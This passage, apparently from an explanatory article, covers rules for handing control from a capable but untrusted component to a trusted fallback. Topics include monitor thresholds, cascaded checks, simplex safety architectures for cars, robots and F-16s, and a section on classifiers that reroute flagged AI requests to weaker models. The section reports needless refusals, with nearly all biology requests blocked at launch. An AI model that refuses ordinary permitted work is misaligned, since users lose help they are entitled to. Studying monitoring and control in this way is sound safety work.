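The oldest close relative of this threshold in machine learning is Chow's rule, from 1970, for a program that may decline to classify an input. As Mozannar and Sontag (2020) summarise it in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, if the penalty is 1 for a mistake and always c for declining, the program should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. The threshold V / (V + L) is Chow's rule with c equal to that fraction. In the 10,000-task example, c is about 0.003, so the capable component's output should take effect only if it is at least 99.7% likely to be harmless.

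Chow's rule gives every refusal the same penalty, whatever happens next, while learning to defer also counts the errors of the expert who takes over. Mozannar and Sontag define the system's loss as the classifier's loss on the inputs it keeps plus the expert's loss on the inputs it hands over. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right about that input as the classifier's best guess.

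*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for several experts. The system defers to the expert most likely to be right about the input if that expert is more likely to be right than the classifier. A designer with two or three possible fallbacks could choose between them in the same way.

These methods improve on a single threshold because they estimate the fallback's ability for each input, which allows V to vary. They can also change how the components are trained. Mozannar and Sontag describe data from two groups, where the expert handles the larger group perfectly. A simple classifier trained on all the data might classify neither group well. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can specialize in the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert. Similarly, a designer might train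 the trusted component mainly on the kinds of task that the monitor tends to flag, since the trusted component will rarely do any others.

Often the designer can't retrain the capable component, perhaps because another company makes it. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) address this with a two-stage method that keeps the existing predictor fixed and learns only which component should handle each input.

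Most of this work counts mistakes without weighing their severity, which is a weakness for safety purposes. In the 10,000-task example, an untrusted output with probability p of being harmful has a 0.9 × (1 − p) chance of success, against 0.6 for the trusted component. A rule that maximised accuracy would override only if p were above one third. Accounting for the severity of harm lowers the threshold to 0.3%, which is over 100 times lower.

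Mozannar and Sontag's general formula accepts any penalties, and in the two-stage method of Mao and colleagues the designer could assign a penalty of 100 to a harmful output and 1 to an ordinary failure. But Mozannar and Sontag concentrate on plain misclassification, and Montreuil and colleagues consider only that. Unequal penalties also make learning harder when harm is rare. A training set of 10,000 tasks would contain about ten harmful examples, and these would account for much of the total penalty.

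### Scores that are not probabilities

A threshold of 0.3% is only useful if a score of 0.3% means a 0.3% chance of harm. Many scores aren't accurate probabilities. In Mozannar and Sontag's training method, for example, the system divides 100% between the possible answers and the option of deferring to an expert. It then estimates the expert's accuracy by dividing deferral's share by the answers' combined share. If deferral gets 60%, the estimate is 0.6 / 0.4, or 150%, which is impossible for an accuracy.

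Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) prove in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that a family of similar methods has this problem because they treat deferral as another class. Capping the estimate at 100% removes the impossible values but leaves the overconfidence. Their method estimates the expert's accuracy separately, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%. Montreuil and colleagues add that duplicating an expert distorts the shared scores without changing which decision is best. A system can therefore make good decisions using scores that would be useless as probabilities.

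If a designer has labelled test data, the simplest remedy is to ignore what the scores appear to mean and choose the threshold using the false-alarm and detection rates at each setting. The designer can measure both rates on the test data, and the table for the 10,000 tasks uses only these rates. This works as long as higher scores generally go with a higher chance of harm.

Scores also overstate the probability of harm when the monitor's training data contained a far larger share of harmful outputs than real use does. Suppose a monitor trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs gives an output a 75% chance of being harmful, which is accurate for data with that mix. The odds are 3 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 3. In the 10,000-task example, where only one task in 1,000 is harmful, the true probability is about 0.3%, right at the threshold for an override.

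Counting is also difficult, because there may be very few harms to count. If a monitor catches 8 of 10 harmful test outputs, a standard 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 44% to 97%. The total loss at the 5% setting could then be anywhere from about 175 to 705 successes, so the designer could not be sure that this setting beats the 1% setting.

### Limits on overrides or on missed failures

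Sometimes the fallback has limited capacity. For example, a person might be able to take over only about 105 tasks a day. If the system handles 10,000 tasks a day, the designer should override the 105 with the highest probability of harm, which corresponds to the 1% setting. If V varies between tasks, it is better to rank them by expected saving, p × L − (1 − p) × V.

Expanding capacity enough for the 5% setting would add about 400 overrides a day and reduce the loss by 180 successes, so each extra override is worth about 0.45 of a success on average, which the designer can compare with the cost of hiring. The designer should treat a quota as a ceiling. Even with capacity for 2,000 overrides, they should stop at about 500, because any more would increase the loss. A quota is also a poor defence on a day with unusually many harmful outputs, since the person could run out of time before getting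 through them all.

A company or regulator might instead cap the share of harmful outputs that the system may miss. This is a version of the Neyman–Pearson problem, which involves minimising one kind of error while limiting the other. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that a threshold on the likelihood ratio is still the best rule, because no other rule using the same scores makes fewer needless overrides while missing the same share of harmful outputs. But the cap now determines the threshold, so nobody has to estimate L or the base rate.

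The cap still implies a judgment about how many successes are worth giving up to prevent one harm. In the 10,000-task example, a 10% cap rules out every monitor setting except the 20% one. If one harm counts as much as 100 lost successes, this raises the total loss from 350 to 650. The cap makes sense only if a harm counts as much as at least 300 lost successes. The cap also limits the rate of missed failures, not their number. If an upgrade increased the harmful outputs from 10 to 100, a monitor that missed 5% of them would let through an average of five instead of 0.5.

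Showing that a system meets a cap takes many harmful examples. To be 95% confident that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of them, a designer must test it on 59 and see no misses. Ordinary use would produce that many in about 59,000 tasks. Most designers will probably have to construct the examples instead, and a monitor that catches constructed harms may not catch real ones.

### A cheap check followed by a costlier one

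Designers can often do better by screening every output with a check that uses few resources, then sending the suspicious ones to a more accurate check that would use too many resources to run on everything. Suppose the first check uses the 20% setting and flags about 2,008 of the 10,000 tasks. The second check clears 95% of the harmless flagged tasks and confirms 90% of the harmful ones. About 100 needless overrides remain, and an average of 1.45 harms get through. The total loss is about 175 successes plus the resources the second check uses, compared with 350 successes for the best single setting. The second check is worthwhile if the resources for each use are worth less than about 0.087 of a success.

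If the two checks' errors are correlated, the second will clear fewer of the flagged harmless outputs than expected from its overall record. It also can't catch harmful outputs that the first check let through, so the first check should lean towards flagging too much.

With the figures above, the second check can change the decision only for outputs with a probability of harm between about 0.02% and 3%. For rare, severe harms, it is therefore a mistake to send it the outputs about which the first check is least certain, those with scores near 50%. If the second check clears an output with a 50% chance of being harmful, the chance is still nearly 10%, far above the 0.3% threshold, so the system should override such outputs without running the second check.

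In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of uncertainty as a guide. They studied systems that label conversations with a language model as high-stakes or low-stakes. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, scores each conversation, and a rule decides whether to request a second score from a larger model. An earlier method sent the larger model the conversations on which the probe was least certain. This wastes a request if the larger model is no better than the probe on that conversation, and it never corrects a probe that is confident and wrong.

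In one of the paper's cases, a user asked how best to damage someone's car. The probe confidently rated the conversation as low-stakes, so the uncertainty method didn't refer it to the larger model. In another, the probe correctly rated a radiology report as low-stakes, but the uncertainty method referred it to the larger model, which rated it incorrectly.

Pona and colleagues trained a second probe to predict how much the larger model's score would improve on the first probe's. When at most 35% of conversations could go to the larger model, their method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the earlier one.

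Their method sets its threshold on separate test data and can guarantee, at a chosen level of confidence, either a limit on the use of the larger model or a limit on the error rate. The limit on use can always be met, because a system that never consults the larger model satisfies it. If no threshold can guarantee the limit on errors, the procedure returns none. A designer worried about rare harm should apply the error guarantee to missed failures rather than overall accuracy, because in the 10,000-task example a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate. The test sets in the study contained equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, so its accuracy figures wouldn't carry over to a setting where failures are this rare.

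### Uber's one-second delay

A second check takes time, and some systems have very little. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and a human operator sat at the wheel as the fallback.

The NTSB found that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded its record of her movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph.

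The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called "action suppression", so that the software could verify the hazard or the operator could take control. The company told investigators it was concerned about false alarms causing unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. She had spent most of the previous six seconds looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

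When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. Uber had designed the software to brake hard only if that would avoid a collision altogether, and otherwise to sound an alert and slow down gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB's preliminary report had described emergency braking as not enabled under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior" (quoted in Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg*, 2018).

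Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. In the previous year and a half, its cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those followed unnecessary braking.

Still, the design weighed the losses wrongly in two ways. The harm from a second check includes any harm that could happen while it runs, and this one used up most of the time left. Braking moderately during the check would have done little harm if the alarm had been false. The design also gave no value to slowing a collision it couldn't prevent. L should measure how much harm an override prevents, even if some harm still happens. Uber later changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make a crash less severe.

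The car also had a simpler safeguard, Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from both. Fear of false alarms was not the reason. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact, avoided the collision in 17 cases and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber's software recognised the emergency only 0.2 seconds later than that, but Volvo's system would have acted at once.

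### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

The AI company Anthropic uses a threshold rule for its Claude Fable models. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check every request, and a flagged request usually goes to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the current rule. Flagged requests involving offensive cybersecurity go to Claude Opus 4.8, and those about biology, chemistry or the development of frontier language models go to Claude Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning have no fallback model. In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice that the model has changed. The classifiers also read files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch.

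The harm here is misuse by the user. The weaker model counts as trusted because it could give a malicious user less help, though it also has its own safeguards.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both correct and needless switches. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" caused a needless switch, though Anthropic soon fixed the problem.

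Anthropic had expected this. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology requests at launch, because misuse could be catastrophic and the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier, and biology-related switches fell by about 85% in its tests. According to Anthropic, the new version still generally flags harmful requests and requests that both researchers and attackers might make. By then the fallback for biology was Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so users should also have lost less from each needless switch.

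Outsiders can't work out how severe a harm Anthropic's threshold assumes, because neither the 5% nor the 85% is a false-alarm rate and the company gives no detection rate to go with them. Anthropic says that, as of September 2026, its false-alarm rates were lowest for biology, the development of frontier models and attempts to copy a model's abilities, but it gives no figures. For the later Fable 5.1, it chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cybersecurity. Under the rule, a more capable model raises L, which lowers the probability of harm needed to justify an override.

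An average over all sessions also hides how unevenly switching affects users. Most users may never see a switch, while Anthropic says that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. Using different base rates for different users could help. A suspicious request from a verified vaccine laboratory is much less likely to be malicious than the same request from an anonymous account, so switching should require stronger evidence. Anthropic has begun to do something similar by offering verified life-science organisations more permissive safeguards, and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions considering "account trust signals".

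## Switching while the fallback can still recover, and switching back

A threshold on each output is enough when tasks don't affect one another, but a car's speed and position carry over from one command to the next. The switching rule for such a system has to check whether the fallback could still prevent harm if it took over after the next command. Overrides can also last much longer than a single decision, so the designer needs a second rule for returning control to the capable component.

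### What the fallback can still rescue

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish three sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state that meets the safety requirements at that moment, such as any in which a car has not hit a wall. The *recoverable set* contains the states in the constraint set from which the fallback would keep the system within the requirements from then on if it took over immediately. The *backup set* is usually smaller still, and contains states that are easy to hold indefinitely, such as a car stopped in a safe place or an aeroplane circling at a safe height.

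Suppose a car is d metres from a wall, is moving towards it at v m/s, and can brake at up to 1 m/s². It needs v²/2 metres to stop, so its state is recoverable if v² ≤ 2d. At 8 metres, the highest recoverable speed is 4 m/s. At 5 m/s the car would still be in the constraint set, because it hasn't hit anything, but it would hit the wall at 3 m/s even with full braking. A rule that checked only the constraint set would trigger the fallback too late.

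The recoverable set depends on the fallback as well as the car. If the fallback could brake at only half that rate, the highest recoverable speed at 8 metres would be 2.8 m/s, and the rule would have to override the capable controller at any higher speed. A better fallback can therefore make the system more useful, even if it rarely acts.

Checking only whether the present state is recoverable can also trigger the switch too late. Suppose the car is 8 metres from the wall at 3.5 m/s, which is recoverable, and the capable controller commands full acceleration of 1 m/s² for half a second. The car is then 6.125 metres from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, but the highest recoverable speed at that distance is 3.5 m/s. Even if the fallback then braked as hard as it could, the car would hit the wall at about 1.9 m/s.

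The rule must therefore predict the next state and override the command if that state is not recoverable. It would reject the acceleration but allow the car to coast for half a second, which would leave it 6.25 metres from the wall, where the limit is 3.54 m/s. If the car starts in a recoverable state, every accepted command leads to another recoverable state, and the fallback never leaves the recoverable set, then the car can never hit the wall. This is true however the capable controller works.

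A designer can instead test the present state with a margin, ε. Let h = 2d − v², which is zero at the edge of the recoverable set and positive inside it. The fallback takes over when h ≤ ε. (Hobbs and colleagues reverse this inequality in one example, though their explanation describes the correct rule.) The margin has to cover the most that h could fall before the next decision. Half a second of full acceleration lowers h by 2v + 0.5, so a fixed ε would have to be 8.5 to cover speeds up to 4 m/s. That is larger than necessary at low speeds. A car moving at 1 m/s would trigger the fallback 4.75 metres from the wall, although the next-state test would allow full acceleration until the car was 1.75 metres away.

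Making decisions more often reduces the margin needed. Full acceleration from 3.5 m/s lowers h by 7.5 between decisions when they are 0.5 seconds apart, but by only 1.42 when they are 0.1 seconds apart.

### Calculating the safe region in advance, or looking ahead

For the car, the designer can write the recoverable set as a formula that a program checks almost instantly. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) do something similar for more complicated systems in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that is negative in every unsafe state and that, once positive, stays positive while the fallback is in control. The car's h works this way because full braking keeps it constant.

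Their rule uses the function's present value and rates of change to predict its value one control period ahead. It then subtracts the largest error the prediction could contain, and overrides the command if the result is zero or less. In the car example, h starts at 3.75 and falls at 14 per second under full acceleration, so the prediction for half a second later is −3.25. Subtracting the largest possible error, 0.5, gives −3.75, so the rule overrides the command. The rule also overrides any command given when the system is so close to its operating limits that the error estimate might stop being valid before the next decision. Damare and colleagues used this rule for a small electricity grid, with a neural network controlling the voltage and a conventional controller as the fallback.

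Formulas of this kind are hard to find for systems with many variables. The available methods often find only part of the true recoverable set, which leads to needless overrides. Alternatively, a program can check each proposed command at run time by simulating what would happen if the fallback took over immediately afterwards. It accepts the command if the simulated path meets the safety requirements throughout and ends in the backup set. The simulation can stop there because the fallback can hold the system in that set indefinitely.

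Look-ahead adapts more easily to new conditions, since engineers can update the simulation instead of recalculating a whole region. But it takes computing time, and its predictions become less accurate further ahead. A simulation also checks only a finite number of moments, so it could miss a brief violation between two of them. Most designs combine the two approaches, and the larger the backup set engineers work out in advance, the shorter the simulation can be.

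A look-ahead test also needs assumptions about how everything else will move. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) tried such a test on one-tenth-scale racing cars. Their program calculates the whole area the car could reach in the next moments, allowing for errors in its measurements and its model. It switches to a safety controller if that area overlaps an obstacle or the area an opposing car could reach. They assume that the opposing car will keep its speed and direction, which is reasonable only for a short time.

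### Keeping a checked plan in reserve

All of these rules assume that engineers have a fallback they understand well enough to prove what it can rescue. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show how to manage without one. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under software control.) Their system always keeps a backup plan that it has already checked, and it repeats the following steps at each decision:

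1. The capable controller proposes a command.
2. A backup planner, which may also be unreliable, proposes a sequence of commands that begins with that one and should end somewhere safe.
3. A trusted decision module simulates the sequence. It accepts the sequence only if the system would meet every safety requirement throughout, and would go on meeting them if it repeated the last command forever.
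4. An accepted sequence replaces the stored plan. If the module rejects the sequence or runs out of time, it keeps the old plan.
5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and deletes it from the plan.

Suppose the car is again 8 metres from the wall at 3.5 m/s, and its stored plan is to brake until it stops. The planner proposes accelerating for half a second and then braking. After accelerating, the car would need 8 metres to stop but have only 6.125, so the module rejects the sequence and the car brakes as its stored plan specifies. If the capable controller had proposed coasting for that half second, the car would then have needed 6.125 metres to stop and had 6.25, so the module would have accepted.

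Mehmood and colleagues prove two theorems about this design. Under the safety theorem, the system will always meet its requirements, whatever the capable controller and the planner do, if it starts with a plan that is safe forever and the decision module accepts only such plans. This follows because the stored plan is safe at the start, the module replaces it only with another safe plan, and the system only follows the stored plan.

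A module that rejected every proposal would satisfy the safety theorem but would be useless. The transparency theorem gives conditions under which the capable controller always stays in charge. Each of the controller's commands must lead to a state from which some safe plan exists, the planner must find such a plan whenever there is one, and the module must accept every safe plan. If the planner misses a safe plan, the module overrides the controller needlessly, which makes the system less useful but not less safe.

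The second condition of the safety theorem is demanding because the module needs accurate measurements, a sound model of the system and correct limits on outside disturbances. Designers still have to estimate the probability that the module contains a flaw. They should also prevent the untrusted programs from crashing the module's computer, and Mehmood and colleagues suggest giving those programs their own hardware.

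They tested the design on simulated F-16s spaced evenly around a circle and flying towards its centre. The capable controller steered each aircraft straight across, which would have caused a collision. The planner used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. The initial plan was for every aircraft to fly in clockwise circles forever.

When the neural networks acted directly as the fallback in a test with three aircraft, two of the aircraft came within 175 feet of each other. Less than 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Under Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with 15. In a test with four aircraft, both designs were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, compared with 1,600 feet under Black-Box Simplex. Black-Box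 Simplex therefore interfered less with the capable controller's direct routes.

A margin of half a foot was possible only because the F-16 test included no errors in measurement or movement, so the simulated aircraft behaved exactly as the module predicted. Real aircraft would need a larger margin. In a separate test with seven simulated robots, the module allowed for such errors by checking every state they could lead to, which took about two milliseconds.

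Computing time could also be a problem. The F-16 simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. In the two seconds between decisions, a single processor handling all 15 aircraft in turn could simulate only about the next seven seconds of flight, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. If a check finished late, the aircraft would stay safe by following the stored plan, but the override could be needless.

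### Several fallbacks, in simulation and on a real robot

If no single fallback can recover the system from every state that matters, a designer can provide several. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) did this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. The fallback that drives at 1 m/s can recover from more states, while the one that drives at 1.5 m/s usually recovers sooner. The rule accepts a command if either fallback could recover from the predicted next state, and the robot can change from the slower fallback to the faster one during a recovery.

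The states each fallback can recover from also depend on how sharply the path bends, so Jäger and colleagues calculated a separate recoverable region for each range of curvature. This took about 100 minutes of computing for each fallback. While driving, the robot checks only the regions that match the path ahead, and its state must lie in all of them. This gives the capable controller more freedom than a single region valid for every possible bend would. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, out of the 50 available.

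Adding the second fallback produced a modest gain, letting the capable controller stray slightly further from the path before being overridden. In simulations with deliberate faults, the robot was on average 0.44 metres from the path when a fallback took over, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with each fallback alone.

In these simulations the robot moved exactly as the calculations assumed, and predicting one control period ahead kept it within the limit in all 4,000 runs. But the real robot's wheels slip and its motors respond with a delay. Jäger and colleagues repeated the test on circular paths and varied how far ahead the rule predicted. The table shows their results summed over all fallbacks and curvatures.

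| Prediction | Overrides | Violations of the 1-metre limit | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period (0.05 s) | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 5 periods (0.25 s) | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 10 periods (0.5 s) | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 15 periods (0.75 s) | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

Predicting further ahead makes the fallback take over earlier, which compensates for errors in the model. In a more realistic simulation that included wheel slip, predicting 10 periods ahead had seemed to be enough. On the real robot, it led to three violations, all in tests where both fallbacks were available. They happened when the robot switched directly to the faster fallback during a recovery, so adding a second fallback also introduced a new type of failure.

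The 15-period setting came from trial and error, and the proof doesn't cover it. Seventy overrides without a violation are consistent with a violation rate of up to about 4%. A designer who relies on a calculated recoverable set should therefore treat the proof as a starting point and measure how much extra margin the real machine needs.

### Returning control

After the danger has passed, the capable controller should get control back, or the system will lose the benefit of having it. Hobbs and colleagues call a design *unlatched* if it returns control as soon as the condition that triggered the fallback no longer holds. A *latched* design keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the system reaching a particular state, or a human operator inspecting the problem.

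Black-Box Simplex is unlatched, meaning it returns to the capable controller as soon as the module accepts a new plan. In one test with 12 simulated robots, the module rejected 10 proposals, and every robot still reached its target without a collision. But an unlatched system can switch back and forth rapidly near the edge of the recoverable set. This can wear out motors, and passengers would notice if a car repeatedly braked as hard as possible and then released the brakes.

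One remedy is hysteresis, which sets a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it away. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) applies it to groups of robots. The fallback takes over if the safety margin is smaller than the most it could fall in one control period. It returns control only when the margin is more than m times that amount, so the capable controller should keep control for at least m periods.

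Under a similar rule for the car, a larger m keeps the fallback in control for longer. Suppose the car makes ten decisions a second, and the fallback takes over at 3.5 m/s, 6.825 metres from the wall. If the capable controller regains control once the car could accelerate fully for one period and still be recoverable, the fallback brakes for only a tenth of a second. If the capable controller then accelerated again, the fallback would take over at the next decision. If the car must be able to accelerate for two periods, the fallback brakes for 1.9 seconds. With five periods, it brakes for 3.1 seconds and slows the car to 0.4 m/s.

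Another remedy is to keep the fallback in control for a minimum dwell time, whatever happens. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) simulated about 1.2 million recoveries by an earlier fallback for a delivery robot. The slowest recovery that started within the recoverable region took 12.45 seconds, so the paper made every override last at least that long.

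On a simulated square track, the learned controller alone averaged 0.73 m/s but strayed up to 1.38 metres from the path. With the fallback available, the robot stayed within 0.71 metres, but its average speed fell to 0.49 m/s, the same as with the fallback alone. Jäger and colleagues attribute the low speed to the long dwell time and a cautious estimate of the recoverable region. On a gently curving track, the robot was almost as fast with the fallback available as without it.

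A robot in use can also stray further than it did in any simulation. The simulated recoveries that started within the recoverable region never strayed more than 0.68 metres from the path. When the team deliberately used a badly trained controller on the square track, the robot strayed up to 0.94 metres. It exceeded the simulated maximum because the simulations had not included such sharp corners.

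The team's 2026 design replaced the dwell time with a condition on the robot's state. Control returns once the robot is close enough to the path and pointing nearly along it. Recoveries with both fallbacks then averaged about 2.5 seconds in simulation, although the robot and fallbacks also differed from those in the earlier design. Where the system can measure its state reliably, a condition like this seems better than a fixed time, which has to be long enough for the slowest recovery.

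### Why the return rule can be a rough guess

Damare and colleagues prove that their rule for taking control away is safe, but they use a rule of thumb for giving it back. Control returns when h is at least its current rate of change multiplied by m control periods, and the system is far enough inside its operating limits. The first condition assumes h will keep changing at about its present rate, which may be wrong.

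A wrong guess about when to return control need not cause harm, because the safety argument depends only on the forward rule. The system is in a recoverable state when control returns. If the forward rule checks every command after that, it will reject the first one that would lead out of the recoverable set, and the fallback will take over again. The fallback must be able to start from any recoverable state, but it doesn't matter how recently it was in control. Returning control too early therefore leads to extra switching, and returning it too late wastes the capable controller's ability.

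This works only if the forward rule also checks the first command after the return. In Damare and colleagues' decision logic, a decision that returns control tests only the return condition. In the car example, h doesn't change during full braking, so a rule that measured its rate of change then would get zero and could return control with almost no margin. One unchecked half-second of acceleration might then make a crash unavoidable. Applying the forward rule to that first command as well would solve the problem. The two-threshold rule for groups of robots is less exposed to this problem because it uses the fastest rate at which the margin could fall, not the current rate.

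The argument also covers only the harms that the safety requirements describe. If the capable component is a person, for example, handing back control without warning could be dangerous even in a recoverable state. The designer should then treat the return rule as part of the safety case.

### A late rescue by design

Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, is a look-ahead design with a single fallback manoeuvre, a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. Because the manoeuvre is fixed, engineers could verify it in advance. It also matches what pilots learn in training. The system returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain, and the pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre at any time.

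The rescue of an unconscious student pilot in May 2016 shows how late the system takes over. A voice in the cockpit called out "altitude, altitude" just before the jet fell through 11,000 feet. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, three times ordered the student to recover, and the automatic manoeuvre began only at about the time of the third call. The system had to act this late because the "do not interfere" requirement meant leaving a conscious pilot time to pull up first.

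The designers also considered that bad information from a failed navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The system therefore monitors the equipment it relies on and will not activate if any of it has failed. The pilot then has no protection, but the fallback can't cause a crash.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. According to the same page, 75% of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. These figures don't include needless activations, so they show only part of the system's performance. Its spread to more aircraft suggests that pilots accept it. The F-35 received it in 2019, and the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets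 and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS...* Israel's F-16s will get it soon, as NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported in December.

Auto GCAS solves an easier problem than many fallbacks do. The ground doesn't move, the aircraft carries a map of it, and climbing away from it is nearly always safe. The designers could also list the exceptions, such as refuelling and landing, and block the manoeuvre in those cases.

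### Fallbacks that failed in context

A driverless car's usual fallbacks are to pull over or to stop, and either can cause harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard, hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over to get out of traffic, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise explained the cause in its recall report to the US road safety regulator that November. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and it responded to side impacts by pulling over. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay where they were after a similar crash.

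Pulling over is normally a good way to reach a backup state, because a car at the roadside is less likely to be hit than one in a lane, but it was the wrong choice here because there was a person under the car. A look-ahead test could have approved the manoeuvre if it checked only for obstacles on the route to the kerb. The car had also already stopped, so moving again needed its own justification. After a collision that the software can't identify with confidence, it is probably safer for the car to stay put until a human has looked at the scene, even though this blocks a lane.

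Stopping and asking a human can also fail. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless cars stalled in the streets. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

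Waiting a few seconds for an answer is a sensible fallback for a single car, but one event triggered it in many cars at once, and they all depended on the same staff and streets. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 8. If a power cut raises this to 30, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait an hour. A test with one car would never reveal this, so designers of a shared fallback need to test it with as many simultaneous requests as a single event could cause.

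## Holding losses within a fixed margin of the trusted baseline

If no single loss would be a disaster, the operator can let the capable component learn during operation, as long as the total reward falls no more than an agreed margin below what the trusted component would have earned.

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a fictional company, Zonlex, that earns money from clicks on its website. Its engineers have refined the current page for years. The manager suspects that other pages would earn more, but Zonlex needs cash for its daily operations and can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. Any algorithm has to try other pages to find a better one, but standard learning algorithms experiment so wildly at first that using one could put the company at risk.

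This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, whose name comes from slot machines. In each round, a learner chooses one of several options and observes only that option's reward. Its *regret* is the difference between what it earned and what the best option would have earned over the same rounds. In a conservative bandit, one of the options is the baseline, whose average reward μ0 the company knows from long use. After every round t, the learner must satisfy

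total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ0 × t

where α is the share of the baseline's earnings that the company is willing to lose. For Zonlex, α is 0.1.

### A budget for trials

Wu and colleagues call the difference between the two sides the budget:

Z_t = total expected reward so far − (1 − α) × μ0 × t

The company stays within its limit as long as Z_t never falls below zero. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per round. With α at 0.1, the required total rises by 0.45 per round, so each baseline round adds 0.05 to Z_t. An untested option might earn nothing, in which case trying it would lower Z_t by 0.45. Nine baseline rounds are therefore enough to offset one trial. After those nine rounds the company has earned 4.5, which is exactly what the limit requires after ten, so it can earn nothing in the tenth and still meet the limit.

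Trials become cheaper as evidence accumulates. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, keeps a confidence interval for each option, meaning a range that very probably contains the option's true average. ("UCB" stands for upper confidence bound.) In each round it does the following:

1. It selects the option whose range has the highest upper end, because that option could be the best.
2. It calculates the lowest plausible budget after trying this option, counting every trial so far, and the proposed one, at the lower end of the relevant range.
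3. If that budget is zero or more, it tries the option. Otherwise it uses the baseline.

Once the lower end of an option's range reaches 0.3, another trial reduces the budget by at most 0.15, which three baseline rounds offset. When the lower end reaches 0.45, trials no longer reduce the budget, and above 0.45 they add to it.

The second step also revalues old trials whenever new evidence arrives, which greatly reduces the number of baseline rounds needed. Suppose an option has an average reward of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 1, and the company wants 99% confidence. With the simplest interval in the paper, the lower end would reach 0.45 after about 2,500 trials. Those trials would need about 4,900 baseline rounds if the algorithm never updated the value it first gave each one, but they need only about 1,600 with revaluation. After roughly 700 trials, each new one improves the estimate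 for all the earlier ones enough that no more baseline rounds are needed.

### What the limit costs

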